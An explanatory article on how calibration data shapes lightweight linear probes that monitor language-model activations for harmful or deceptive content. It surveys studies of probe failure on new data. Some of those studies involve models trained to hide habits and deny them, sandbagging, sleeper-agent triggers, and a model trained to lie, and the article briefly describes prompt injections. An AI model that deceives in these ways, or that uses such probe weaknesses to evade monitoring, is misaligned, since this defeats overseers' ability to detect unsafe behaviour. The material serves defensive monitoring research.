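# How the choice of calibration data shapes the reliability of lightweight safety probes

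## What is a safety probe, and which data does it depend on?

A safety probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that reads a language model's internal activations and flags inputs or outputs that look harmful, deceptive or otherwise unsafe. Developers use probes to monitor deployed models. The probe scores each prompt or reply and raises an alarm if the score is above a fixed threshold. The operator can then block the answer or pass the case to a slower classifier that uses more compute.

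The technique is older than its use in safety. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted linear classifiers to the layers of image-recognition networks to see how well each layer separated the classes. They compared these probes to thermometers because each was trained separately from the network and did not affect it. Safety researchers use the same method with different labels. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes now used in user-facing versions of Gemini. Deception is another common target. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies probes meant to detect when a model intends to mislead.

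### Activations and the linear score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. Most probes use activations from the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as a running sum of the token's original embedding and the output of every layer so far. Each layer takes its input from this sum. The activation vector has hundreds of coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones; in Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, it has 4,096.

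A prompt has many tokens but needs a single score, so the developer must also decide which tokens' activations to use. Wu and Wei (2026) compare two probes in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, and the simpler one uses only the activation of the prompt's last token. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) averages the activations of the last eight tokens. Both methods produce one vector, x, per prompt.

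The coordinates of x can differ greatly in scale, and a coordinate with large values would dominate a sum merely because of its units. Many developers therefore normalise first. For each coordinate i they subtract a mean μᵢ and divide by a standard deviation σᵢ, both computed on a set of example prompts:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

The probe's score is then

s(x) = w·z + b

where w·z multiplies each coordinate of z by its weight and adds up the products, and b is a constant offset. The vector w is the probe's direction. Geometrically, the score measures how far z lies along w, and, as Tsatsos points out, any movement of the activation perpendicular to w leaves the score unchanged. A linear probe thus reduces several thousand numbers to a position on one line. Two prompts that differ in every other respect get the same score if they fall at the same place on it.

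### Two ways of finding the direction

The simpler way to obtain w is to subtract one class mean from the other. The developer collects labelled examples, the direction set, averages the normalised activations of the unsafe examples to get m₊ and those of the benign examples to get m₋, and sets

w = m₊ − m₋

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic applied this recipe, on raw activations, to models they had built to misbehave in response to a hidden trigger. Their smallest direction set held two texts. In both, an assistant is asked whether it is a helpful AI, and it answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. With one example per class, the difference of means is one activation minus the other.

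Logistic regression instead searches for the w and b that best predict the labels. It converts each score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and minimises

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

where y is 1 for an unsafe example and 0 for a benign one. The last term penalises large weights, and with small direction sets it matters a good deal. When activations have 4,096 coordinates and the developer has 200 examples, there are in general infinitely many directions that separate the two classes perfectly. The labels alone cannot decide among them, and the penalty selects one.

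The two methods weight the same examples differently. A difference of means gives every example in a class of n the same weight, 1/n, in the class mean, wherever the example lies. In logistic regression, an example's influence on the fit is proportional to p − y, the error in its predicted probability, so examples near the boundary or on the wrong side of it have more influence than those the probe classifies correctly and confidently.

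Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, describe a case in which the difference of means and logistic regression give different directions. In their example, a model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another, and the two are not perpendicular. If the unrelated feature varies equally among true and false statements, it averages out, and the difference of means points along truth. Logistic regression tilts away from the unrelated feature because its variation makes the classes harder to separate. This tilt helps on new data from the same source. Marks and Tegmark get a similar tilt by replacing w with Σ⁻¹(m₊ − m₋), where Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, and they reserve that correction for data distributed like the training set. However, averaging does not remove a feature whose average differs between the classes. If the unsafe examples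 are longer, or mostly about chemistry, length or chemistry enters w under both methods.

### What makes a probe lightweight

One alternative to a probe is a second language model that reads every conversation. Kramár and colleagues note that this can double the cost of a service if the second model is about as capable as the first. A probe instead uses activations that the monitored model already computes in its forward pass, the run through the layers that produces its answer. The only extra computation is the probe's own arithmetic. For example, Wu and Wei's last-token probe has 3,584 weights for a model with 7 billion parameters.

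Probes also need little training data. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) reports that a developer can train a linear probe on one layer with tens to hundreds of labelled examples. The choice of examples matters because there are so few. In a difference of means over 20 examples per class, each example contributes a twentieth of its class mean, so one odd prompt can noticeably change the probe's direction.

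### The three jobs of calibration data

Calibration data consists of the small curated datasets used to build a probe. A normalisation set provides the means μ and standard deviations σ, a direction set provides the direction w, and a threshold set, usually containing only benign examples, provides the score above which the probe raises an alarm.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduces an earlier deception detector on the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3. The detector is a logistic regression on activations normalised with statistics from the training data, and its threshold was set on 1,000 benign samples from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions. According to Natarajan and colleagues, the direction set for detectors of this type consists of simple factual statements, each paired once with an instruction to be honest and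 once with an instruction to be deceptive. The direction and the threshold therefore depend on quite different kinds of text.

To set the threshold τ, the developer chooses a tolerable rate of false alarms, α, and takes the (1 − α) quantile of the benign scores:

τ = Q₁₋α({s(x) : x in the threshold set})

In practice, setting τ means sorting the benign scores and taking the value that a share α of them exceeds. With 200 benign prompts and α = 1%, τ is the 198th lowest score, and two prompts score above it. The probe flags x whenever s(x) > τ. The offset b does not affect which prompts the probe flags, because it shifts τ and every score by the same amount.

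Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *Beyond AUROC* and point out that some of its parts depend on others. Changing the threshold examples changes τ but not the scores. Changing the direction examples changes the scores, including the benign scores used to set τ, so the developer has to recompute τ. New normalisation statistics change both the direction and the scores.

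Some studies use other threshold rules. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) places the threshold midway between the mean scores of the two classes, and Tsatsos reports results at a threshold of zero, where logistic regression gives "unsafe" a probability of one half. Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of errors on a validation set. Of these rules, only the quantile lets an operator choose a target false-alarm rate in advance. The actual rate only approximates that target, because a finite threshold set introduces sampling error.

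Terminology varies between papers. Tehabsim and colleagues use "calibration data" only for the threshold set and call the direction set "reference data", while *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) uses "calibration pairs" for the direction examples. That paper also notes that choosing the layer and choosing the threshold each require more labelled examples, which are easy to overlook when a probe is advertised as needing only a handful.

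Statisticians often use "calibration" in a different sense, to mean adjusting predicted probabilities so that, among cases given a probability of 70%, about 70% turn out positive. Platt scaling, which *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) applies to one of its probes, does this by fitting an S-shaped curve that maps scores to probabilities. As long as the curve rises, it keeps the scores in the same order, so an operator who converts the threshold through the same curve will flag exactly the same prompts as before. A probe can therefore have well-calibrated probabilities in this sense and still have a badly placed threshold.

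### A worked example in two dimensions

Three measures describe how well a probe performs. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign examples that it flags, and the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of unsafe examples that it flags. Together they form the probe's operating point, and both change with the threshold. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe example scores above a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect ranking.

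This example uses six invented prompts and a model whose activations have two coordinates. We use all six prompts to normalise the activations and compute the probe's direction, and we also use the benign ones, A, B and C, to set the threshold.

| Prompt | Class | Activation x | Normalised z | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | benign | (2, 30) | (−1.5, −1) | −9.5 |
| B | benign | (4, 30) | (−0.5, −1) | −4.5 |
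| C | benign | (4, 70) | (−0.5, 1) | −0.5 |
| D | unsafe | (5, 30) | (0, −1) | −2 |
| E | unsafe | (7, 70) | (1, 1) | 7 |
| F | unsafe | (8, 70) | (1.5, 1) | 9.5 |

The two coordinates have means 5 and 50 and standard deviations 2 and 20, which gives the normalised column. The unsafe mean is then (0.83, 0.33) and the benign mean is (−0.83, −0.33), so their difference is (1.67, 0.67). Multiplying the difference by three gives whole numbers, w = (5, 2), without changing how the prompts rank, because three is positive. With b = 0, prompt A scores 5 × (−1.5) + 2 × (−1) = −9.5, and the other scores are calculated the same way.

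We set the budget α to 1/3, which is too high for real use but convenient with three benign points. The threshold is then the middle benign score, −4.5. The probe flags C, D, E and F, so the FPR is 1/3 and the TPR is 3/3. The AUROC is the fraction of unsafe–benign pairs in which the unsafe prompt scores higher. This is true of every pair except D and C, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89.

If we replace the benign prompt B with another benign prompt, G, at (6, 70), and still test on the original six prompts, the outcome depends on which of B's roles G fills.

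Adding G only to the threshold set leaves the means, the standard deviations and w unchanged. G scores 4.5, so the benign scores become −9.5, −0.5 and 4.5. The threshold rises to −0.5, and the probe now misses D.

If G replaces B everywhere, all three steps change. The benign and unsafe prompts now have the same average second coordinate, so that coordinate has zero weight in w. The probe ranks prompts by the first coordinate alone and separates the original six without error.

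| Role of G | Means | Standard deviations | w | τ | FPR | TPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (original) | 5, 50 | 2, 20 | (5, 2) | −4.5 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.89 |
| threshold only | 5, 50 | 2, 20 | (5, 2) | −0.5 | 0 | 2/3 | 0.89 |
| all three jobs | 5.33, 56.67 | 1.97, 18.86 | (4.06, 0) | −2.74 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the original direction set, prompts with a high second coordinate were mostly unsafe. G is a benign prompt with a high second coordinate, so adding it to the direction set breaks that association. Adding it to the threshold set instead can only raise the alarm threshold, and the probe then misses an unsafe prompt it had detected before. AUROC changes with the direction but not with the threshold, so an operator can't work out the false alarm rate from AUROC alone.

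### Familiar and unfamiliar test data

Testing a probe on its own calibration examples makes it look more reliable than it is. In the toy case, the quantile rule fixed the original FPR of 1/3 on those examples in advance. A fair test needs examples that were not used to build the probe, and these can come from two kinds of source.

An in-distribution test uses held-out examples from the same source as the calibration data. Natarajan and colleagues, for example, train on 80% of a dataset and test on the remaining 20%. Both parts share topics, phrasing and labelling habits, along with any accidental differences between the classes, so a probe that relies on those differences will still do well.

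An out-of-distribution test uses data from a different source than the training data. The same researchers train probes on short factual statements and test them on ten separate datasets of richer scenarios in which the model deceives. Kramár and colleagues leave very long prompts and known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) out of training and test on both. Accuracy usually falls in such tests, sometimes severely.

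Some tests are harder than a random split but easier than a move to another dataset. Tsatsos trains on part of XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that share alarming words, and tests each time on a type of prompt left out of training, which might be figures of speech, for example. The probe then faces new content from the same source.

Test data can also be in-distribution for a probe's direction set but out-of-distribution for its threshold set, or the reverse. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds on curated instructions and then measure false alarms on prompts that real users typed into chatbots. These prompts are out-of-distribution for the threshold set, whatever the direction set contained. A probe can still rank attacks above benign prompts even when its false-positive rate is far from α.

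## How much accuracy is lost on data from another source, and why?

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests and then tested them on harmful requests from two other collections. In-distribution accuracy was above 98%, but accuracy on the new collections ranged from 0% to 43%.

Wang and colleagues studied seven chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They took the last layer's activation at the last token of each prompt and fitted a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest margin. The benign examples came from Alpaca and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, two public sets of questions that a model should not answer. A fifth of this data served as the in-distribution test. The out-of-distribution tests used Dolly, a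 set of ordinary instructions, and HarmBench and AdvBench, two sets of harmful requests. The table gives the range of accuracy across the seven models.

| Harmful examples in the direction set | Same source | Dolly (benign) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100% | 79.2–87.6% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 89.0–95.2% | 0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

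Probes on larger models did not reliably do better. With ForbiddenQuestions as the harmful class, the probe detected 7.5% of HarmBench on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma and none on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. The choice of layer also made little difference. In three models, probes on the first, middle and last layers all detected between 23% and 46% of AdvBench.

### Lost ranking or misplaced threshold?

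HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts, so "accuracy" on them is the TPR at the classifier's default threshold, while accuracy on Dolly is one minus the FPR. A low TPR can have two different causes, and the TPR alone isn't enough to tell which one is responsible.

Suppose a probe's score is s = h + 3c, where h is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a benign one, and c is 1 if the prompt has a certain phrasing and 0 otherwise. In the direction set, every harmful prompt has that phrasing and no benign prompt does. Harmful prompts score 4 and benign prompts score 0, so a threshold of 2 separates them perfectly. In a new source where no prompt has the phrasing, harmful prompts score 1 and benign prompts score 0. The TPR falls to zero, but the AUROC is still 1, and a lower threshold would separate the two classes. In another source, only the benign prompts have the phrasing. Harmful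 prompts still score 1, so the TPR is also zero, but benign prompts score 3. The AUROC is 0, and any threshold low enough to flag the harmful prompts also flags all the benign ones.

The Dolly results narrow the range of possible AUROCs a little. The AUROC is the share of harmful–benign pairs in which the harmful prompt scores higher. Flagged prompts score higher than unflagged ones, but the order of two prompts that are both flagged or both unflagged is unknown. If a probe flags a share t of the harmful prompts and a share f of the benign ones, its AUROC must therefore lie between t(1 − f) and 1 − f(1 − t). For the best result on AdvBench, from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, t is 43.4% and f on Dolly is 16%, so the AUROC could be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.91.

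Still, a misplaced threshold is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In nine of the fourteen combinations of model and direction set, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly's benign prompts than of HarmBench's harmful ones. The larger Gemma model's ForbiddenQuestions probe had classified data from its own source almost without error. Yet it flagged 10% of Dolly and none of HarmBench, so its AUROC on that pair of datasets can be at most 0.90.

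### What the probes had learned

To find out what the probes relied on, Wang and colleagues ran three further studies. They first trained naive Bayes classifiers, which use only how often words and short word sequences occur in a prompt. On held-out data from the same sources, these classifiers reached 84% to 100% accuracy, mostly above 95%. Wording alone is therefore enough to do well on this test, but that does not show that the probes relied on wording. Tsatsos later wrote that both the probes and naive Bayes fail on new distributions, which goes beyond the published results because the study reports none for naive Bayes on new datasets.

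In a more direct experiment, GPT-4o rewrote harmful prompts to remove the harm but keep the sentence structure, for example changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". Across three models and four harmful datasets, the probes correctly labeled only 8% to 37% of the rewritten prompts as benign and flagged the rest as harmful. Logistic regression and a small neural network did about as badly as the support vector machine.

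GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned versions of AdvBench and HarmBench, keeping their harmless content but changing their phrasing. Accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%, so the probes had evidently learned to associate a style of request with harm. However, the manipulation was imperfect. The instructions for creating the cleaned prompts asked for similar-sounding substitutes, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money", so some of these prompts were odd English that still resembled the original. Paraphrasing also changed more than sentence structure, since it replaced one writer's habits with GPT-4o's.

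Vocabulary also mattered. The probes flagged between 40% and 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which contain alarming words such as "kill".

These results are examples of shortcut learning, in which a classifier relies on a feature that predicts the label in its training data but not elsewhere. The fitting procedure does not favour the intended feature over a shortcut. The direction set here contrasted Alpaca's instructions with harmful questions, but it lacked harmless prompts written in the style of the harmful ones. A direction for either harm or style would therefore have separated the two classes. The cleaned prompts tested the distinction between harm and style, which was absent from the training labels.

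When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was malicious, the models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. The researchers conclude that the models can detect harm but the probes fail to use that information. The comparison is slightly uneven, because asking about harmfulness may cause a model to compute things at its last token that it does not compute when it processes the request alone.

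### Leaving out one dataset at a time

A direction set with one benign and one harmful source makes shortcuts easy to find. Fomin (2026) used a much more varied set in *When Benchmarks Lie*, with 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The harmful class includes requests for dangerous information, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in an email, document or tool output to take control of an AI agent.

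A logistic-regression probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, which draws training and test prompts from the same datasets. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, the AUROC over all held-out prompts was 0.912, a loss of 8.4 points. The loss was 8.0 points for Gemma-3-27B, and 15.4 and 16.5 points for two small Qwen models.

The pooled figure does not show the large differences between datasets. Among those with both harmful and benign prompts, the AUROC ranged from 0.994 for one general prompt-injection set to 0.655 for BIPIA, a set of injections in emails, code and tables. The ranking itself was therefore worse on some sources. The best threshold for each dataset also varied, from a probability of 0.01 to 0.73. Both failures in the toy example above thus occur in practice.

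A probable reason for the loss is that datasets are easy to recognise. A classifier trained on the same activations to name a prompt's source was right 89% of the time. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, so for those eleven the source determines the label. Accuracy also fell on mixed datasets. On one set split evenly between malicious and benign prompts, accuracy was 94.5% when the training data included other prompts from that set and 69.1% when it included none.

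Fomin's evidence that shortcuts cause the loss is weaker. Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses each activation as a small number of more interpretable features. Of the 50 features with the largest weights in the probe, 14 lost more than half of their weight when some dataset was left out of training. Deleting those features changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, presumably because other features carried the same information. Fomin also removed from the raw activations the 16 directions that best identified the dataset, which made the probe worse by 1.75 points on average. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one set of email injections and fell by 34 on a set of injections in tool outputs. Removing random directions had almost no effect. This suggests that some directions that identify a dataset also carry information about harm, so a developer cannot simply delete them. None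 of the seven standard remedies Fomin tried improved accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, found a similar loss on a narrower task. They used nine models and seven benchmarks of safe and unsafe prompts. Their best single-layer probes had a mean AUROC of 0.941 when the training data included all seven benchmarks and 0.842 on a benchmark left out of training. Results on the left-out benchmarks again varied widely, from 0.751 on ToxicChat, a set of real users' conversations, to 0.975 on XSTest.

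Sim and Park also compared difference of means with logistic regression by building one detector from class-mean directions and another from logistic-regression boundaries, both using every layer. In-distribution, the logistic-regression version was clearly better, at 0.954 against 0.911. On left-out benchmarks, both scored 0.889. On the three hardest benchmarks, the logistic-regression boundaries kept 31% of their class separation on the training data, while the class-mean directions kept 92%. This fits Marks and Tegmark's point that the tilt of logistic regression helps on data from the same source.

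### Deception probes

Probes for deception also lose accuracy on data from another source, and how much they lose depends first on what the researcher counts as new data. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe trained on a small Qwen model's lies about one subject, such as geography, and tested on lies about another, such as science. The AUROC was 1.000 in all six such transfers. But changing only the topic is a weak test. Every lie came from the same prompt template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the template.

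Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B with role-playing dialogues in which the assistant is either honest or deceptive, then tested it on entirely different scenarios. The AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two datasets about a simulated trader who conceals insider trading, and 0.606 on one about sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming.

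Probes trained directly on those three datasets reached 0.87 to 0.95, even when Yoo and Skapars restricted them to the 100 directions along which the role-playing activations vary most. The activations therefore contained the information, but the role-playing probe was using the wrong direction. Yoo and Skapars searched the 100 directions and found subsets of 8 to 15 that worked far better. With such a subset, a probe whose weights came only from role-playing data reached 0.832 on sandbagging. The search needed labelled examples from the new dataset, so it shows that a better direction exists but doesn't help a developer who lacks those examples find it. In a second method, which didn't need such labels, a language model described what each direction seemed to encode and rated how general it was, and the researchers kept the 19 with the highest ratings. This raised the AUROC from 0.706 to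 0.881 on the harder trading set, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, involves a still larger change of data. It compares models prompted to lie with models trained to conceal something. The prompted models give false answers to trivia questions that they can answer correctly. For the trained lies, the researchers fine-tuned two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to produce 13 models, each with a hidden habit that it denies when asked. For example, one assumes that the user is female, and another deliberately does badly at maths in English.

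One of the detectors is a version of the deception probe from the previous section, with its threshold set to flag 1% of Alpaca replies. Its median balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and the share of honest replies left unflagged, was 0.85 when models were prompted to lie but 0.52 when they were trained to lie, where 0.5 is chance. Cooney and colleagues fitted a new probe for every model, so the drop did not come from using an old probe on a changed model.

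The AUROC fell much less, from 0.91 to 0.75, and comparing the two measures shows roughly why accuracy fell. If the scores of lies and honest replies follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.91 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 0.83 at the best threshold, and 0.75 corresponds to about 0.68. On that assumption, around half of the fall in accuracy comes from poorer ranking and the rest from a threshold that is badly placed for the new data.

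The trained models differ from the prompted ones in both the origin and the subject of the lie, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. To separate these differences, Cooney and colleagues prompted untrained models to behave like the ones with a secret about the user's gender. The probe was near chance on these as well, so training cannot be the only reason it failed. Their alternative, a probe that reads the model's yes-or-no answer to the follow-up question "did you lie?", scored 0.85 on the prompted version of this secret. Its drop from 0.81 to 0.65 on the trained models is therefore more plausibly an effect of the fine-tuning.

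Some labels may also be wrong, in which case even a perfect detector would score below 1. A false statement counts as a lie only if the model believes it is false. The researchers kept replies in which the model's written reasoning showed this belief, but they warn that some may still be mislabelled.

### Probes that kept more of their accuracy

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the best results on new data. The probes use Llama-3.3-70B's activations to detect conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They were trained only on synthetic data and tested on six outside datasets, five of them written by people, including medical notes, mental-health posts and attempts to provoke harmful answers. Their mean AUROC on these datasets was above 0.91.

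The researchers had taken unusual care over the direction set. When they asked GPT-4o for high- and low-stakes prompts, the prompts relied too much on particular words, so they had it first invent situations and then write several prompts for each, in four languages and in various lengths, tones and styles. They discarded examples with ambiguous stakes and used a word-count classifier to remove those in which a word like "minor" or "trivial" revealed the label. Probes trained on only one language, tone, length or style did about as well on the others.

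The probe still relied on some shortcuts. It flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency". Phrases such as "responsible money laundering" could lead it to miss a harmful request. On the mental-health posts, it did worse than nearly all the language-model classifiers in the comparison, and the researchers could not identify why. Further training on just 32 labelled examples from the development portion of a test dataset clearly improved the probe's performance, so at least part of the remaining loss came from the choice of training data.

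A probe can also have a high AUROC but a modest detection rate. McKenzie and colleagues report that, at an FPR of 1%, their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, while the best language-model classifier caught 55%. They recommend using the probe as a first filter that passes doubtful cases to a model that uses more compute.

Tsatsos tested whether probes detect anything beyond what the words of a prompt reveal. He trained probes on four base models with XSTest, where "How can I kill a Python process?" has a counterpart that asks about killing a person. He compared them with a text-only baseline, a logistic regression on short sequences of characters. On types of prompt left out of training, the probes averaged an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the baseline. The probes scored higher on every left-out type in every model, which is good evidence that they do more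 than detect keywords.

The probes' advantage over the baseline was smaller on OR-Bench, which comes from another source and contains both toxic prompts and prompts that sound harmful but that its moderators judged safe. The baseline fell to 0.64 and the probes to between 0.67 and 0.84. The largest model's probe still beat the baseline by 0.20, but the Llama-3.1-8B probe beat it by only 0.03, and their uncertainty intervals overlap.

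Tsatsos also counted how many prompts each probe flagged at the default threshold of zero, which he had not validated on any data.

| Prompts | Share flagged, across four models |
|---|---|
| OR-Bench, toxic | 59–81% |
| OR-Bench, harmless but alarming | 29–42% |
| Alpaca, ordinary instructions | 0–3% |

A developer who checked for false alarms only on Alpaca would have expected very few. The probes responded partly to whether a prompt looked harmful, so only tests on benign prompts that look harmful showed how common false alarms could be.

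### Why the studies disagree

The table lists the main results. The studies use different data and use probes to detect different properties. They also measure success differently, so the rows are not directly comparable.

| Study | Data used to find the direction | Measure | Reference result | New data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Alpaca and one harmful set | accuracy; TPR on new data | 99–100% | 0–43% |
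| Fomin | all datasets but one | pooled AUROC | 0.996–0.999 | 0.83–0.92 |
| Sim and Park | six of seven benchmarks | AUROC | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Yoo and Skapars | role-playing dialogues | AUROC | 0.87–0.95 (trained on target) | 0.61–0.87 |
| Cooney and colleagues | factual statements | balanced accuracy | 0.85 (prompted lies) | 0.52 (trained lies) |
| McKenzie and colleagues | varied synthetic prompts | AUROC | not comparable | above 0.91 |
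| Tsatsos | XSTest | AUROC | 0.88–0.93 | 0.67–0.84 |

The effect of the data is easiest to see on AdvBench, which two of the studies tested using the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Wang and colleagues detected 15% or 42% of AdvBench prompts, depending on the harmful set used in training, while Fomin detected 91%. The studies differ in their classifier and in some details of how they present prompts to the model, but the most obvious difference is that Fomin's direction set drew on many more sources, including HarmBench, whose prompts produce activations similar to AdvBench's. When Fomin left out both datasets together, accuracy on the pair fell from 71% to 45%. Using more sources makes it more likely that one of them resembles the new data, but it offers less protection against an attack unlike any of them.

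Even a varied direction set does not guarantee high accuracy for a particular combination of model and dataset. Fomin's held-out accuracy on the same set of injections in tool outputs was 98.9% with Llama-3.1-8B and 0% with the smallest Qwen model.

When the data source changes, the meaning of the label can change too. McKenzie and colleagues kept the definition of "high-stakes" the same by having GPT-4o label both the training and the test data on one scale, and they removed ambiguous cases from both. Because only the source of the conversations changed, this is a clean test of transfer between sources, but it probably overstates the probe's accuracy on real traffic, where ambiguous cases remain. The researchers note that the probe may have learned GPT-4o's interpretation of "high-stakes", although human annotators largely agreed with that interpretation.

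In the less successful studies, the label covered different things in different datasets. XSTest labels a prompt by whether a well-calibrated model should refuse it, while OR-Bench labels it by whether its moderators judged it toxic. Some of the apparent errors in Tsatsos's test may be disagreements between these two labeling schemes. Fomin's "malicious" class includes both a request for weapons instructions and a line in an email that tells an agent to forward private data. The email line may contain no alarming words, and a direction that detects the weapons request won't necessarily detect it. Cooney and colleagues' definition of a lie covers both a false answer to a trivia question and a trained denial of a hidden habit, but a model need not represent them in the same way.

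The studies also disagree partly because they use different measures. Wang and colleagues report a TPR near zero at a threshold carried over from the training data, while McKenzie and colleagues report a mean AUROC above 0.91, which does not depend on a threshold, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. On new data, Fomin, Cooney and colleagues, and Tsatsos all found that probes ranked examples less accurately and that thresholds chosen on other data fit the scores less well.

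## How does the construction of contrast pairs change what a probe detects?

Many of the probes that failed on new data had learned a style or a data source instead of the property their developers intended. Contrast pairs are meant to prevent this by using two examples that differ only in that property, such as the same question with an honest and a dishonest answer. *AASE* (2026), a monitoring framework built from lightweight probes, trains on pairs to separate the safety signal from topic and style. But two texts rarely differ in only one respect, and any other difference that is consistent across the pairs also affects the direction the probe learns.

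### What averaging over pairs removes

Let xᵢ⁺ and xᵢ⁻ be the activations of the two halves of pair i. Their difference has two parts:

xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ⁻ = dᵢ + eᵢ

Here dᵢ is the change due to the intended property and eᵢ is the change due to everything else that differs. Averaging over n pairs gives the difference-of-means direction:

w = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ⁻) = d̄ + ē

The subtraction cancels whatever the two halves share, as Bajwa and Poesio (2026) note in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. To see what happens to the rest, suppose that feature k, such as length or politeness, differs by aᵢₖ in pair i, and that one unit of it moves the activation by a vector uₖ. Then

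w = d̄ + Σₖ āₖuₖ

where āₖ is the average of aᵢₖ over the pairs. If the unsafe half is sometimes longer and sometimes shorter, with no tendency either way, the average length gap shrinks towards zero in proportion to 1/√n. If the unsafe half is always longer, the average settles at the typical gap, however many pairs the developer adds. More pairs only estimate the confound more precisely.

Shuffling the partners in the contrast pairs doesn't change this direction, w, because the mean of the differences equals the difference of the means. Logistic regression doesn't use the pairing either. Pairs help because writing them forces the developer to give both classes the same topics and phrasing.

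To illustrate the effect of length, suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a benign one, and the second is the prompt's length in tens of words. A developer writes four contrast pairs and later lengthens two of the benign prompts.

| Pair | Harmful length | Benign length | Gap | Benign length, rewritten | New gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | +1 | 2 | +1 |
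| 2 | 4 | 2 | +2 | 2 | +2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | +1 | 3 | −1 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | +2 | 7 | −2 |
| Mean | 3.5 | 2 | +1.5 | 3.5 | 0 |

The original pairs give w = (1, 1.5), and the probe's AUROC on them is 15/16, or 0.94. But a new harmful prompt of 10 words scores 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, while a benign prompt of 40 words scores 1.5 × 4 = 6. The rewritten pairs give w = (1, 0), which ignores length, so the harmful prompt scores 1 and the benign prompt scores 0.

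Partial balancing helps less than one might expect. If the harmful half is longer by L in a share p of the pairs and shorter by L in the rest, the average length gap is (2p − 1)L, so reversing the gap in one pair in ten removes only a fifth of the confound. Developers can also balance only the features they have thought of. Whitening, which rescales the activations by their covariance, can reduce some confounds that the developer hasn't identified, but balancing keeps confounds out of the probe's direction in the first place.

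The algebra assumes that features are additive. But a model may represent harm differently in a chemistry question than in a threatening letter. In that case, d̄ is an average over the situations in the direction set and may suit neither case well.

### When two properties never come apart

In some direction sets, the intended property and the confound agree on every example, so the examples cannot be balanced. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this perfect aliasing and studies it in a simple game. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and give the opposite answer to a rival.

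With an ally, the true bit always matches the answer that the game prescribes, so fitting a probe on ally prompts to detect either one produces the same probe. With a rival, the two labels are always opposite, so the probe's AUROCs for them add up to exactly 1. If its AUROC for the true bit is far below chance, the model may have stopped representing the truth, or the probe may be detecting the prescribed answer instead.

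Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to the rival every time. At the last layer, a probe fitted on ally prompts had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival prompts. A probe fitted on both kinds of prompt reached 1.000 on the same activations, so they still encoded the true bit. The second probe also had about twice as many examples, including labelled rival prompts, so separating the labels may not account for the whole gain. The probe may also be reading a stored copy of the bit, since the prompt states it.

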